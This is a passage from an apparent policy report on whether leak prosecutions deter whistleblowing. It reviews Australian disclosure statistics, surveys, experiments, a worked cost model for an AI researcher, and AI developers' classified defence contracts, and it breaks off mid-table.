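The government has drawn a more confident conclusion from the figures. In *Commonwealth Ombudsman report on the operation of the Public Interest Disclosure Act*, Attorney-General Rowland said the first six-monthly report showed that the 2023 reforms "are working", because people were making disclosures and agencies were dealing with them. But some people could be making disclosures, and agencies dealing with them, while many other officials kept quiet.

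Officials may also have given up on the scheme because it is slow. Agencies finished 65 per cent of investigations within 90 days in 2018–19, 49 per cent in 2022–23, 40 per cent in 2023–24 and 28 per cent in the second half of 2025. These delays should in principle allow more officials to go to the press with legal protection, but the Ombudsman grants most requests for more time, including 80 of the 89 it received in that half-year.

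### The intelligence agencies

Witness K's case should have affected his former colleagues most, but the intelligence agencies receive too few disclosures for the counts to show whether it did. If the agencies received qualifying disclosures at a constant average rate of four a year, and people reported independently of each other, about 9 per cent of years would have one or none and about 11 per cent would have seven or more. About 14 per cent of half-years would have none. The recorded figures of seven, one, seven and then zero in six months could easily come from a steady rate of reporting.

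The group has also grown since 2018–19, when it consisted of six agencies. By 2023–24 it included the intelligence work of the Australian Federal Police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission.

The main columns omit many concerns that reach the IGIS. In 2023–24 the IGIS turned away 16 disclosures, 11 of them as personal grievances, and in the second half of 2025 it turned away 17. In a corporate plan for 2025–26, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (2025) described complaints from current and former intelligence staff as increasingly complex, and said the office had to manage how its own Act interacts with the PID Act. An officer's concern may therefore count as a complaint under one law or a disclosure under the other. The figures show that some intelligence staff still go to the IGIS, but not what proportion of those with something serious to report do so.

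### Reports and leaks outside the scheme

These figures mainly cover disclosures made within government, and none of them include leaks to journalists. Neither McBride's 2014 complaint nor his leak to the ABC would have been counted, because he declined to have the complaint treated as a PID Act disclosure and gave his documents to the ABC outside the scheme.

The PID counts also omit a great deal of ordinary reporting. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Fraud and corruption against the Commonwealth 2024–25*, a census of 162 federal bodies, found that they received or detected 14,323 allegations of internal fraud and corruption in one year. Disclosures that met the PID Act's test in 2023–24 contained 404 allegations of every kind. The census includes problems that agencies detected themselves, so the comparison overstates the difference in reporting, but official reporting clearly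 extends far beyond the PID scheme.

This limits what we can learn from the counts about diversion, the possibility that officials who would have gone to the press now report internally instead. If the prosecutions had moved 20 people a year from newspapers to authorised officers, Australian journalism would have changed dramatically, but the shift would have been hard to detect in a total that fell by 280 in one year and 98 in the next. The figures rule out a mass movement into the official scheme between 2018 and 2020, but not a much smaller one.

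Contractors' staff, the group that would include an AI developer's employees, made about 5 per cent of disclosures in 2023–24, or roughly 12. That is too few to show an effect from any prosecution. In 2018–19 most agencies gave contractors no formal training on the scheme, and the Ombudsman suspected that lack of awareness was keeping their numbers down. Many contractors may not have known about the scheme, so the low numbers don't necessarily reflect fear of using it.

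### The longer American record

The United States has prosecuted press sources for much longer, mostly under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law that punishes the unauthorised disclosure of national defence information. Before 2009 such cases were very rare. In 1973 a judge dismissed the charges against Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1985 Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, became the first press source convicted under the Act. The Obama administration charged about eight people, more than all earlier administrations together, and the first Trump administration charged roughly as many in half the time. Totals vary slightly because people disagree about who counts as a press source.

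Leak referrals, in which an agency reports a leak to the Justice Department as a possible crime, rose after eight years of unusually frequent prosecution. They averaged 39 a year from 2009 to 2016, then numbered 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to figures the department released to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. Referrals are a rough measure of leaks, which should have become less common after 2009 if prosecutions deterred them.

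The number of referrals depends on agencies as well as leakers, though. An agency must notice the leak, decide that it matters and believe that the Justice Department will act. In 2017 the Attorney General, Jeff Sessions, publicly promised a crackdown, which would encourage agencies to refer cases they had let go before. A new and divisive administration also gave officials more reasons to leak. The figures don't support the idea that prosecutions had reduced leaking, but there might have been even more leaks without the prosecutions.

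Major leaks did not stop either. The army arrested Chelsea Manning in 2010 for giving hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of surveillance files in 2013, as Manning's trial was starting. Reality Winner, another contractor, sent a news site a single classified report in 2017 and received more than five years in prison. Jack Teixeira, an air national guardsman, posted secret documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023 and received 15 years. These cases are too few to show a trend. Digital storage has also made it much easier for one person to take many files, so leaks could grow larger even if fewer people were willing to leak.

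In the latest case, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman on 23 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. He was a systems developer for a CIA contractor, a job close to that of many AI engineers. According to *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (Department of Justice, 2026), he held a Top Secret clearance and had worked for the contractor since 2022. The CIA had referred the matter. *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026) describes an FBI affidavit alleging that he opened at least five reports in a classified CIA database and shared details with a journalist, who wrote about them between March and early October. The CIA reports concerned Israel and the war with Iran. *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026) adds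 the allegation that he repeatedly looked at material outside his duties and knew the journalist meant to publish it.

No trial has tested these allegations. If they are true, more than 15 years of frequent prosecutions failed to deter a person who had every reason to know about them. But this is only one case, and it differs from a typical whistleblower's. Officials describe the journalist as Brinksman's romantic partner, and the material consisted of intelligence assessments, not evidence that a system had failed. The arrest came 18 days after the last of the articles, which shows contractors that investigators can act quickly.

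### Telling deterrence from diversion

A fall in press leaks after a prosecution could have at least three causes, and each would leave a different pattern in the data.

| Cause | Disclosures to the press | Reports within government | People who saw wrongdoing and told nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fall | No change, or fall | Rise |
| Diversion | Fall | Rise | No change |
| Less wrongdoing | Fall | Fall | Fall |

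Australia publishes rough figures for the middle column and nothing reliable for the other two. The last column matters most, because deterrence and a fall in wrongdoing can produce the same figures in the other two. To fill it, the government would need to ask a large sample of staff the same anonymous questions every year: whether they had seen serious wrongdoing, whether they had reported it, and to whom. Such surveys have their own problems, but they would at least give an estimate of how many staff had seen wrongdoing, against which to compare the number who reported it.

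The Ombudsman could use existing records to publish counts of disclosures by month and subject. Researchers could then look for a change just after an arrest or a sentence, and separate reports of serious crime from complaints about procurement. Applying one fixed definition to past and future years would remove the breaks in the data in 2018–19 and 2023. Federal police could also use existing records to publish the number of leaks that each agency refers to them. Those figures would have the same weakness as the American ones unless agencies also recorded the leaks they noticed but chose not to refer.

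## Surveys, interviews and experiments on what stops people reporting

Official counts miss people who see wrongdoing and tell nobody, so researchers have to find them by asking. Griffith University in Queensland has led two large surveys, both called "Whistling While They Work", in which researchers asked staff what wrongdoing they had seen and what they had done about it. Staff may have remembered acting more bravely than they did, so their answers may overstate how often they reported wrongdoing.

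### How often people report what they see

In 2006 and 2007 the researchers surveyed 23,000 public servants in 118 federal and state agencies and received 7,663 replies. According to Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007), 71 per cent of respondents had seen wrongdoing in the previous two years, and 28 per cent of respondents had formally reported the most serious case they saw, so roughly 39 per cent of those who saw wrongdoing reported it formally.

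The second survey, in 2017 and 2018, covered 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown 2019) gives much higher reporting rates from this survey, at 74 per cent in the public sector and 69 per cent in companies and non-profits. Reporting had probably not doubled in a decade, because the first survey's figure covers only formal reports, while the second survey's figures cover anyone who raised a concern. Most of the organisations in the second survey also already had a strong interest in whistleblowing, so Brown thought the sample was probably unrepresentative. Most studies find that about half of the employees who see wrongdoing report it.

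Neither survey can measure the effect of the McBride and Collaery prosecutions, because the first came too early and researchers carried out much of the second before anyone outside government knew of the charges. Only eight of the 46 organisations were Australian federal agencies. Bullying was the most common of the 15 types of wrongdoing that people reported, and dangers to public health, safety or the environment were the rarest, at no more than 6 per cent of reports. Someone who would report a bullying manager might not report a failed safety test on a secret project.

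### What happens to people who report

In the second survey, 42 per cent of the people who reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it. Managers and compliance staff, describing cases they knew about, put the figure at 34 per cent. Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions* takes a much higher figure from the same project, but "repercussions" presumably covers more than bad treatment by other people.

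Interviews give a darker picture. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Understanding and responding to victimisation of whistleblowers* draws on interviews with 36 whistleblowers and 21 people who had handled their reports, and found that almost all the whistleblowers had suffered harm. The whistleblowers came through a reporting hotline and a support association, and people who join a support association are more likely to have had a bad time. The workforce survey is therefore a better guide to what usually happens after a report, while the interviews better show how serious retaliation affects someone.

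The worst treatment followed reports that mixed a matter of public interest with a personal grievance. Managers and compliance staff thought the person who reported had been mistreated in 54 per cent of these cases. Mixed reports made up 47 per cent of all those made by people in the survey. A manager can easily mistake one for an ordinary workplace complaint and send it to the wrong investigator. An AI tester who says that her boss ignored a failed test and then gave her a poor performance review would be making a mixed report.

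A good written policy may not help much. According to Brown, early analysis suggested that whistleblowers were no less likely to get support in organisations with weaker policies than in those with stronger ones.

### Who goes to the press

Fewer than 1 per cent of whistleblowers go to the media, and only after trying managers or regulators, according to Griffith University's *World's largest whistleblowing project throws weight behind reforms* (2019). About 5,000 people in the second survey had reported wrongdoing, so at most 50 would have gone to the media, too few to draw conclusions about national security.

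Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that people tend to raise concerns internally before going outside. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, pays people for useful tips. Three-quarters of those who received an award had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a post by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI developers. AIWI also reviewed six cases of named whistleblowers and found that all of them had tried internal channels first. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written for Transformer by a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents, reports that sources usually approach the press only as a last resort.

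These findings make it less likely that prosecuting leakers diverts officials to the proper channel. It can do so only for officials who were planning to skip that channel, and most people who go to a journalist seem to have tried it already. If fear keeps them from the press, many will have nobody left to tell. However, the evidence comes from people who eventually spoke up, and those who gave up after one conversation with a manager are harder to find.

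### What journalists say about their sources

People who leak secrets rarely answer surveys about it, so researchers often rely on the journalists whom leakers talk to. In 2009 the legal scholar Lawrence McNamara studied how Australia's security laws had affected journalism since the attacks of 11 September 2001. He found much concern but no measurable impact. A decade later, a University of Queensland team used his study as a baseline and interviewed reporters, editors and media lawyers.

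*Why Australia needs a Media Freedom Act* (Greste and Murray, 2019) reported that the team consistently heard in more than 40 interviews that the chilling effect was real. In April 2019 Mark Maley, the ABC's editorial policy manager, told the team that some stories "should have been told and have not been told". He said the ABC had to warn some people that they had already compromised their anonymity by the way they contacted it. He blamed the espionage law, the law governing ASIO, and the rules that let government agencies obtain phone and internet records.

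Maley spoke two months before police searched the ABC, so his evidence is not about the search. Greste and Murray thought the searches appeared to confirm their findings, but they reported no follow-up interviews. Prosecutors had charged both Collaery and McBride by April 2019, and those cases may have influenced what people said. But Maley's explanation concerned surveillance and statutes, and he mentioned neither prosecution.

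Such a unanimous answer warrants some caution. Greste, whom an Egyptian court had imprisoned over his journalism, was also a founding director of a group that campaigns for press freedom. Journalists have an interest in looser secrecy laws, and, as the article accepts, nobody can count the stories they never published. Still, editors know when they have dropped a story, so their accounts of doing so are stronger evidence than a general feeling that sources have become nervous.

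Rebecca Ananian-Welsh, who led the legal side of the research, pointed out that the espionage offences cover handling information in order to communicate it to a "foreign principal". She argued in the University of Queensland's *Untested espionage laws blast chill winds through news publishing* (2021) that journalists do this every time they publish to the world. Her argument explains why a careful media lawyer might advise against a story, but does not show how often that happens.

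The American evidence is more detailed. Human Rights Watch's *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), a joint study with the American Civil Liberties Union, drew on interviews with 92 people, including 46 journalists, 42 lawyers and five current or former senior officials. Many of the journalists said they were losing sources. They said officials had become less willing to talk, even about unclassified matters, and that reporters were taking longer to produce fewer stories.

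Several interviewees described punishments short of prison. Stephen Engelberg, the editor of the news site ProPublica, compared a security clearance to a driver's licence, because intelligence staff who lose their clearance cannot work. Another journalist knew of a source whose employer fired them after finding signs of contact with reporters a year earlier, though the source had leaked nothing classified. An engineer on a classified AI project could lose her clearance in the same way, long before any prosecutor looked at her case.

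One reporter thought even the failed prosecutions had "the intended effect". Just before the trial of Thomas Drake, an official accused of leaking to the press, the government dropped all its major charges in return for a guilty plea to a minor offence. The judge criticised the government for putting him through "four years of hell". Some of the lawyers knew others who were reluctant to take cases that might attract surveillance, though most of those interviewed planned to keep working.

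The journalists could readily notice that fewer officials returned their calls, but they were less able to tell why. Leak prosecutions had increased, Snowden had just revealed how much the government could monitor, and a new programme was training federal employees to watch for colleagues who might leak. Journalists most often blamed a combination of surveillance and the crackdown on leaks. A few saw no chilling effect, in some cases because they covered subjects such as the Supreme Court.

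### Laboratory experiments

For *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange ran a laboratory experiment with 149 students in Amsterdam. An experimenter asked each student to write a statement encouraging other students to join a study that was plainly likely to harm them. The students could report him to an ethics committee by filling in a form. About 77 per cent wrote the statement, 14 per cent refused and 9 per cent reported him.

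The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. About 65 per cent said they would report the experimenter, and only 4 per cent said they would obey. The students in the real situation did not risk dismissal or prison, so a large gap between intentions and actions can appear without those threats. Surveys of what people would do therefore probably overstate reporting by a wide margin.

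Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested how financial rewards and public judgment affect reporting in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). Participants played out a situation in which a firm could break the law for its own benefit at the public's expense, and an employee could report it. The researchers varied whether the employee received a reward and whether other people could express approval or disapproval. Rewards significantly increased reporting and did little to weaken people's other motives. The prospect of public judgment also increased reporting when the public could see the harm, but reduced it when the public was less aware of the harm.

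That second result is discouraging for anyone who works with secrets. If a safeguard fails on a classified project, the public will probably hear that someone leaked documents before it learns why the failure was dangerous, if it ever does.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) uses a game in which an employer may commit fraud, an employee may report it, and a prosecutor decides whether to investigate. It compares protection that requires only a belief that there was wrongdoing with protection that depends on the facts. The belief-based rule led to more truthful reports but also more false ones, because unproductive employees could report to save their jobs. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against fraud. The stricter, fact-based rule reduced these problems.

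Advocates for AI whistleblowers want the easier rule. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, recommends protecting anyone with a reasonable belief, which is also the PID Act's test. This may well be right for AI work, since an engineer can seldom prove that a failure is dangerous before someone investigates it. But the experiment suggests that the office receiving reports needs enough skilled staff to sort good ones from bad, and Ganz and Koch also call for technical expertise there.

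None of these experiments involved a threat comparable to criminal prosecution. In the two games, participants knew the rules and could lose only small sums of money. The legal protection that Mechtenberg and colleagues tested was against dismissal. No ethics committee would let researchers threaten someone with prison. The experiments are fairly good evidence that rewards, public awareness and the terms of protection affect reporting, but they provide almost no evidence about how strongly a five-year sentence would deter it.

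### What AI developers' staff know about their reporting channels

AIWI has run the main known survey of AI developers' staff. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in August 2025, while the survey was still open, in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

- 55 per cent of respondents did not know that their company had a whistleblowing policy, or did not know where to find it.
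- More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge a risk.
- None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

Most had received no training on the subject. Koch also said some respondents thought their only option in a serious case was to go straight to a journalist. If that is common, poor knowledge of internal channels could lead to the leaks that companies and governments want to prevent.

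AIWI found these people by sending links for each company through its own network and then making a public appeal. This is a weak way to get a representative sample, because people who already worry about safety or distrust their employer are more likely to know AIWI and to answer its questions. Koch thought the core group of insiders numbered only a few thousand worldwide, so the sample was probably small. The unanimous answer about government also suggests that the respondents had a lot in common. AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their policies at the time, and one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, according to Transformer.

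But the direction of the bias depends on the question. AIWI's contacts ought to know more about whistleblower support than their colleagues, so if more than 90 per cent of them could not name a support organisation, the figure for all AI staff may be higher.

Trust in a company's reporting procedures is harder to measure than awareness of them. AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* quotes one respondent who felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures and another who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using them. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn who had taken the training on whistleblowing. This would make people avoid the training, whatever the reason for notifying managers.

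AIWI has since opened a second survey with Coventry University, for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. To keep outsiders from answering, AIWI recruits through known routes, includes trivial questions only an insider could answer, and looks for inconsistent responses. These checks should make the second survey more reliable than the first, but they don't correct for self-selection. Contractors and outside evaluators cannot take part. The topics include barriers to speaking up, but not classified work or prosecution specifically.

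University of Manchester researchers found that AI engineers knew about the ethical risks but that workplace culture prevented them from acting, according to the university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*. The work is part of a doctoral project, and the researchers plan to test the findings with a larger survey.

### Fear of punishment and expecting nothing to happen

Studies find that people stay silent because they are afraid and because they think a report would achieve nothing, but differ on which reason matters more. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Ethics at Work 2018*, a survey of Australian employees, found that 35 per cent of those who knew of misconduct had not spoken up. Asked what influenced their decision, 32 per cent said speaking up might put their job at risk and 27 per cent did not believe anyone would fix the problem. Ganz and Koch call the expectation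 of inaction the primary deterrent.

That expectation is often too pessimistic, at least in ordinary workplaces. In the second Griffith survey, 37 per cent of ordinary employees who had reported something said the organisation had found wrongdoing and dealt with it. Managers and compliance staff said the same of 56 per cent of the cases they knew about. Part of the gap arises because many employees never learn the outcome. An organisation could therefore reduce some of the pessimism by telling people what happened to their reports, which is much easier than removing the fear of dismissal.

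In the workforce surveys, most people who see wrongdoing raise it, whereas the journalists interviewed describe frightened sources. This is the sharpest apparent conflict in the evidence, but both findings can be right, because the surveys mostly concern reports within organisations and the journalists are describing the tiny group who would take a report outside.

### Pay and equity

AI developers' staff have unusually high pay to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earned about US$557,000 a year in total, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity (shares or similar rights). Employees typically receive equity in stages over several years, so someone who loses the job can also lose the equity they have not yet received. Transformer makes the same point about OpenAI, which can dismiss most of its staff at will. Many AI employees also depend on their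 employer for a US visa.

High pay may make some people more willing to report. An engineer who has already sold several million dollars of shares can afford to lose her job more easily than a public servant with a mortgage. No known study has measured whether this effect is larger than the deterrent of having more pay to lose.

### A worked illustration

Everything in this example is invented except AIWI's pay figures. A researcher at an AI developer finds that a model's safeguard does not work, and her managers ignore her. She can stay silent and lose nothing, or report the failure outside the company.

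She would give up $2 million to be sure of preventing the harm. She thinks an outside report has a 20 per cent chance of preventing it, so the report is worth $400,000 to her.

She thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the company will dismiss her if she reports. She would then lose a year's pay of $557,000 and two more years of equity, which would be worth another $557,000 if each year's equity is half her pay. The total loss would be $1,114,000, so the expected cost of reporting is $278,500. She reports because the benefit is larger than this.

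Now suppose the evidence is classified. She thinks there is a 4 per cent chance she will be prosecuted and that half of all prosecutions end in prison. She puts the cost of fighting a case at $1 million and the cost of a prison sentence, including the end of her career, at $8 million. Prosecution would therefore cost her $5 million on average, so a 4 per cent chance of it has an expected cost of $200,000.

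| Her choice | Expected benefit | Expected cost of dismissal | Expected cost of prosecution | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report outside the company, nothing classified | $400,000 | $278,500 | $0 | +$121,500 |
| Make the same report with classified evidence | $400,000 | $278,500 | $200,000 | −$78,500 |
| Use a lawful channel that she trusts | $400,000 | $111,400 | $0 | +$288,600 |
| Use a lawful channel that she expects to ignore her | $100,000 | $111,400 | $0 | −$11,400 |

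A 2 per cent chance of prison is enough to stop her reporting. If she risked only the $1 million in legal expenses, the expected cost of prosecution would be $40,000 and she would report.

In the third row, she can report to an official who has the right clearance and the power to act. The law protects her from prosecution, and she thinks the risk of dismissal falls to 10 per cent. Reporting is now a better choice than it was when nothing was classified. In the last row, the legal protection is just as good, but she thinks reporting through this channel has only a 5 per cent chance of preventing the harm, so she stays silent.

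The result depends heavily on how much she values preventing the harm. If she valued it at $3 million, she would disclose the classified evidence despite the risk. Her exact share of equity matters less, because any figure in AIWI's range leads to the same four decisions. Real people do not usually calculate like this, and some will report because they could not live with themselves otherwise.

She changes her mind at about a 2.4 per cent chance of prosecution. She has no good way of knowing whether the true chance is higher or lower, because nobody counts the people who disclose classified evidence and are never charged. She would probably have to guess from the few cases she has heard of.

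## Contracts and records of AI developers' defence work

The researcher in that example risks prosecution only if her evidence is classified, so how far the warning from McBride's case applies depends on how much of AI developers' work is classified. Contract records and court papers partly show this, mostly for the United States. The work falls into three groups.

- Ordinary commercial work: staff build and test models for the public and for companies.
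- Unclassified defence work: staff do similar things for a military customer, which may want the details kept private but has not classified them.
- Classified work: staff with security clearances handle classified information, often on separate government networks.

Someone who talks about commercial or unclassified defence work is more likely to face dismissal or a lawsuit than prosecution.

### What the Pentagon contracts cover

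In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Little was public about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents. The news site had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records.

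The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models performed and join it in simulated crises. In return they could receive test data based on military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. Google was to brief officials, in both classified and unclassified settings, on adversaries' AI techniques, so one contract can involve both kinds of work, perhaps for the same engineer.

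The contracts also required the companies to forecast the risks of their own products, which gives staff an official reason to tell the Pentagon what could go wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection is strong because a company's managers presumably approve a forecast before the Pentagon sees it, so they could leave out a warning they disagreed with.

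### What the government blacked out

The Pentagon later added items to the contracts, and the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A redacted passage is therefore not necessarily classified, and an employee who disclosed it would not necessarily commit a crime.

OpenAI reportedly finalised its deal for classified networks on 27 February 2026. A contract amendment with that date provides for OpenAI to embed engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. These engineers are the clearest known example of an AI developer's staff who would be doing classified work. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot tell who is supposed to catch a failure once the system is in use. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section,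 but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which could contain one.

AI models decline some requests that their developers consider dangerous, and one disputed contract clause concerns this safeguard. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract left it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a separate page signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

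OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause. Some of its staff could probably say whether the company ever agreed to it, if they were free to.

### Who works on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. DW listed seven: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up. *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, in The Decoder, added Oracle. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or computing power. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying, and an official said some companies had active contracts while others were still awaiting formal ones, according to the Miami Herald. The list therefore overstates how many companies had staff on classified work at the time.

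A developer may also know very little about how the military uses its model. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, questioned whether the Pentagon can get enough data about companies' proprietary systems to monitor how well they perform. A cleared engineer who works with both the developer and the Pentagon could be one of the few people able to see a failure and understand its cause, but secrecy law would restrict whom she could tell.

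### The Google staff letter

On 27 April 2026 Google employees sent their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. The Next Web cited Bloomberg's count of more than 580 signatories, while L'Orient Today quoted a statement that put the number above 600. More than 20 were directors or vice presidents.

Google employees wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They also feared that classification could hide harmful uses from them. An unnamed organiser called classified work "by definition opaque".

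The letter failed. The next day The Information reported that Google had signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. Fortune (2026) wrote that the leadership "dug in its heels". Staff had been more successful in 2018, when they protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract.

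The signatories were objecting to a policy, which they could do without revealing secrets. Their letter is good evidence that hundreds of Google staff would criticise defence work collectively, but weak evidence that any of them would report a failure alone. They also wrote before most of them could have learned anything classified about the project, and once such work begins, the people who know most about it are the least free to discuss it.

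### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following sequence of events from a later court opinion. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

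Two courts have since reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic and found "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Under her order the Pentagon can stop buying Claude, but it cannot tell military contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

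On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. The case depended on a 2018 law about security in government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk if the Pentagon or its contractors kept it in the department's systems.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it would expose companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The exclusion remains in force for now. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

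Anthropic was acting as a company in a dispute over contract terms, so the case is a poor guide to how the government would treat an individual whistleblower. It may matter more to managers, because an executive who has watched a competitor lose its place on military networks could become less willing to pass an engineer's awkward finding to the Pentagon. That is speculation, though. A military customer also has a fair reason to avoid a supplier that wants to restrict lawful operations.

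### Are the White House's safety arrangements classified?

In August 2026 several outlets reported that the White House had worked out safety arrangements with AI developers and would not publish them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) called them "secret safety measures" in its headline. "Secret" could mean that they were classified or only that the White House was keeping them private.

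The arrangements come from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published. It directs officials to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not describe this framework as classified.

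On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete. An official implied that it was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios also reported that the threshold was classified. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia discussed the framework at a meeting on 4 August. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) could not establish whether the secrecy was for national security or some other reason.

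Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, then sued for the records. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 documents it had found, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government relied on three exemptions for the framework, including Exemption 1, which covers classified information. The government therefore now claims that at least part of the framework is classified, which changes, or at least clarifies, its earlier position. Officials may have classified it after August, or the official who spoke to Axios may have been careless. No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

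| Part of the arrangements | Known status |
|---|---|
| Process for measuring cyber capabilities | Classified under the June order |
| Threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Classified, according to Axios |
| Voluntary framework | Apparently unclassified in August; withheld in October partly as classified |
| List of trusted partners | Not public; formal status unclear |

An employee who was given the framework at work could normally check her copy for a classification marking, but an outside evaluator who heard about its contents from a colleague would have no copy to check and could easily rely on what the official said in August.

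The classified measurements could affect many more people, because the order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A tester who works only on a company's public product might learn from an assessment that the product is dangerous, and the law could forbid her to disclose this.

Government reviews already extend well beyond military products. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Forlini describes how, in June, the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Some other commitments are public, including a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed in September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI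 Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

### How large each group is

No AI developer is known to publish how many of its staff hold security clearances, so a rough estimate has to start from contract values. OpenAI's 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Ganz and Koch put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year. If OpenAI paid the same and spent the whole sum on engineers, the contract would pay for about 180.

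The contract probably funds fewer than 180 full-time jobs, because the money must also pay for computing. But more than 180 people could be involved if many of them worked on it part-time, or if OpenAI spent its own money in the hope of winning larger contracts. The estimate also excludes any extra payment for the 2026 classified work. Even a few hundred people would be a small minority at a company with thousands of employees.

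The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine AI firms had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Defense Department work in the last fiscal year. The total includes firms chosen for their large stakes in Pentagon suppliers and does not separate classified from unclassified work.

| Group | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial work | Probably most staff at the large developers | How many see classified assessments of public models |
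| Unclassified defence work | Part of four contracts worth up to $200 million each; Google had supplied Gemini, its AI model, to 3 million Pentagon personnel before its classified deal | How many staff do this work, and how much of it the contracts cover |
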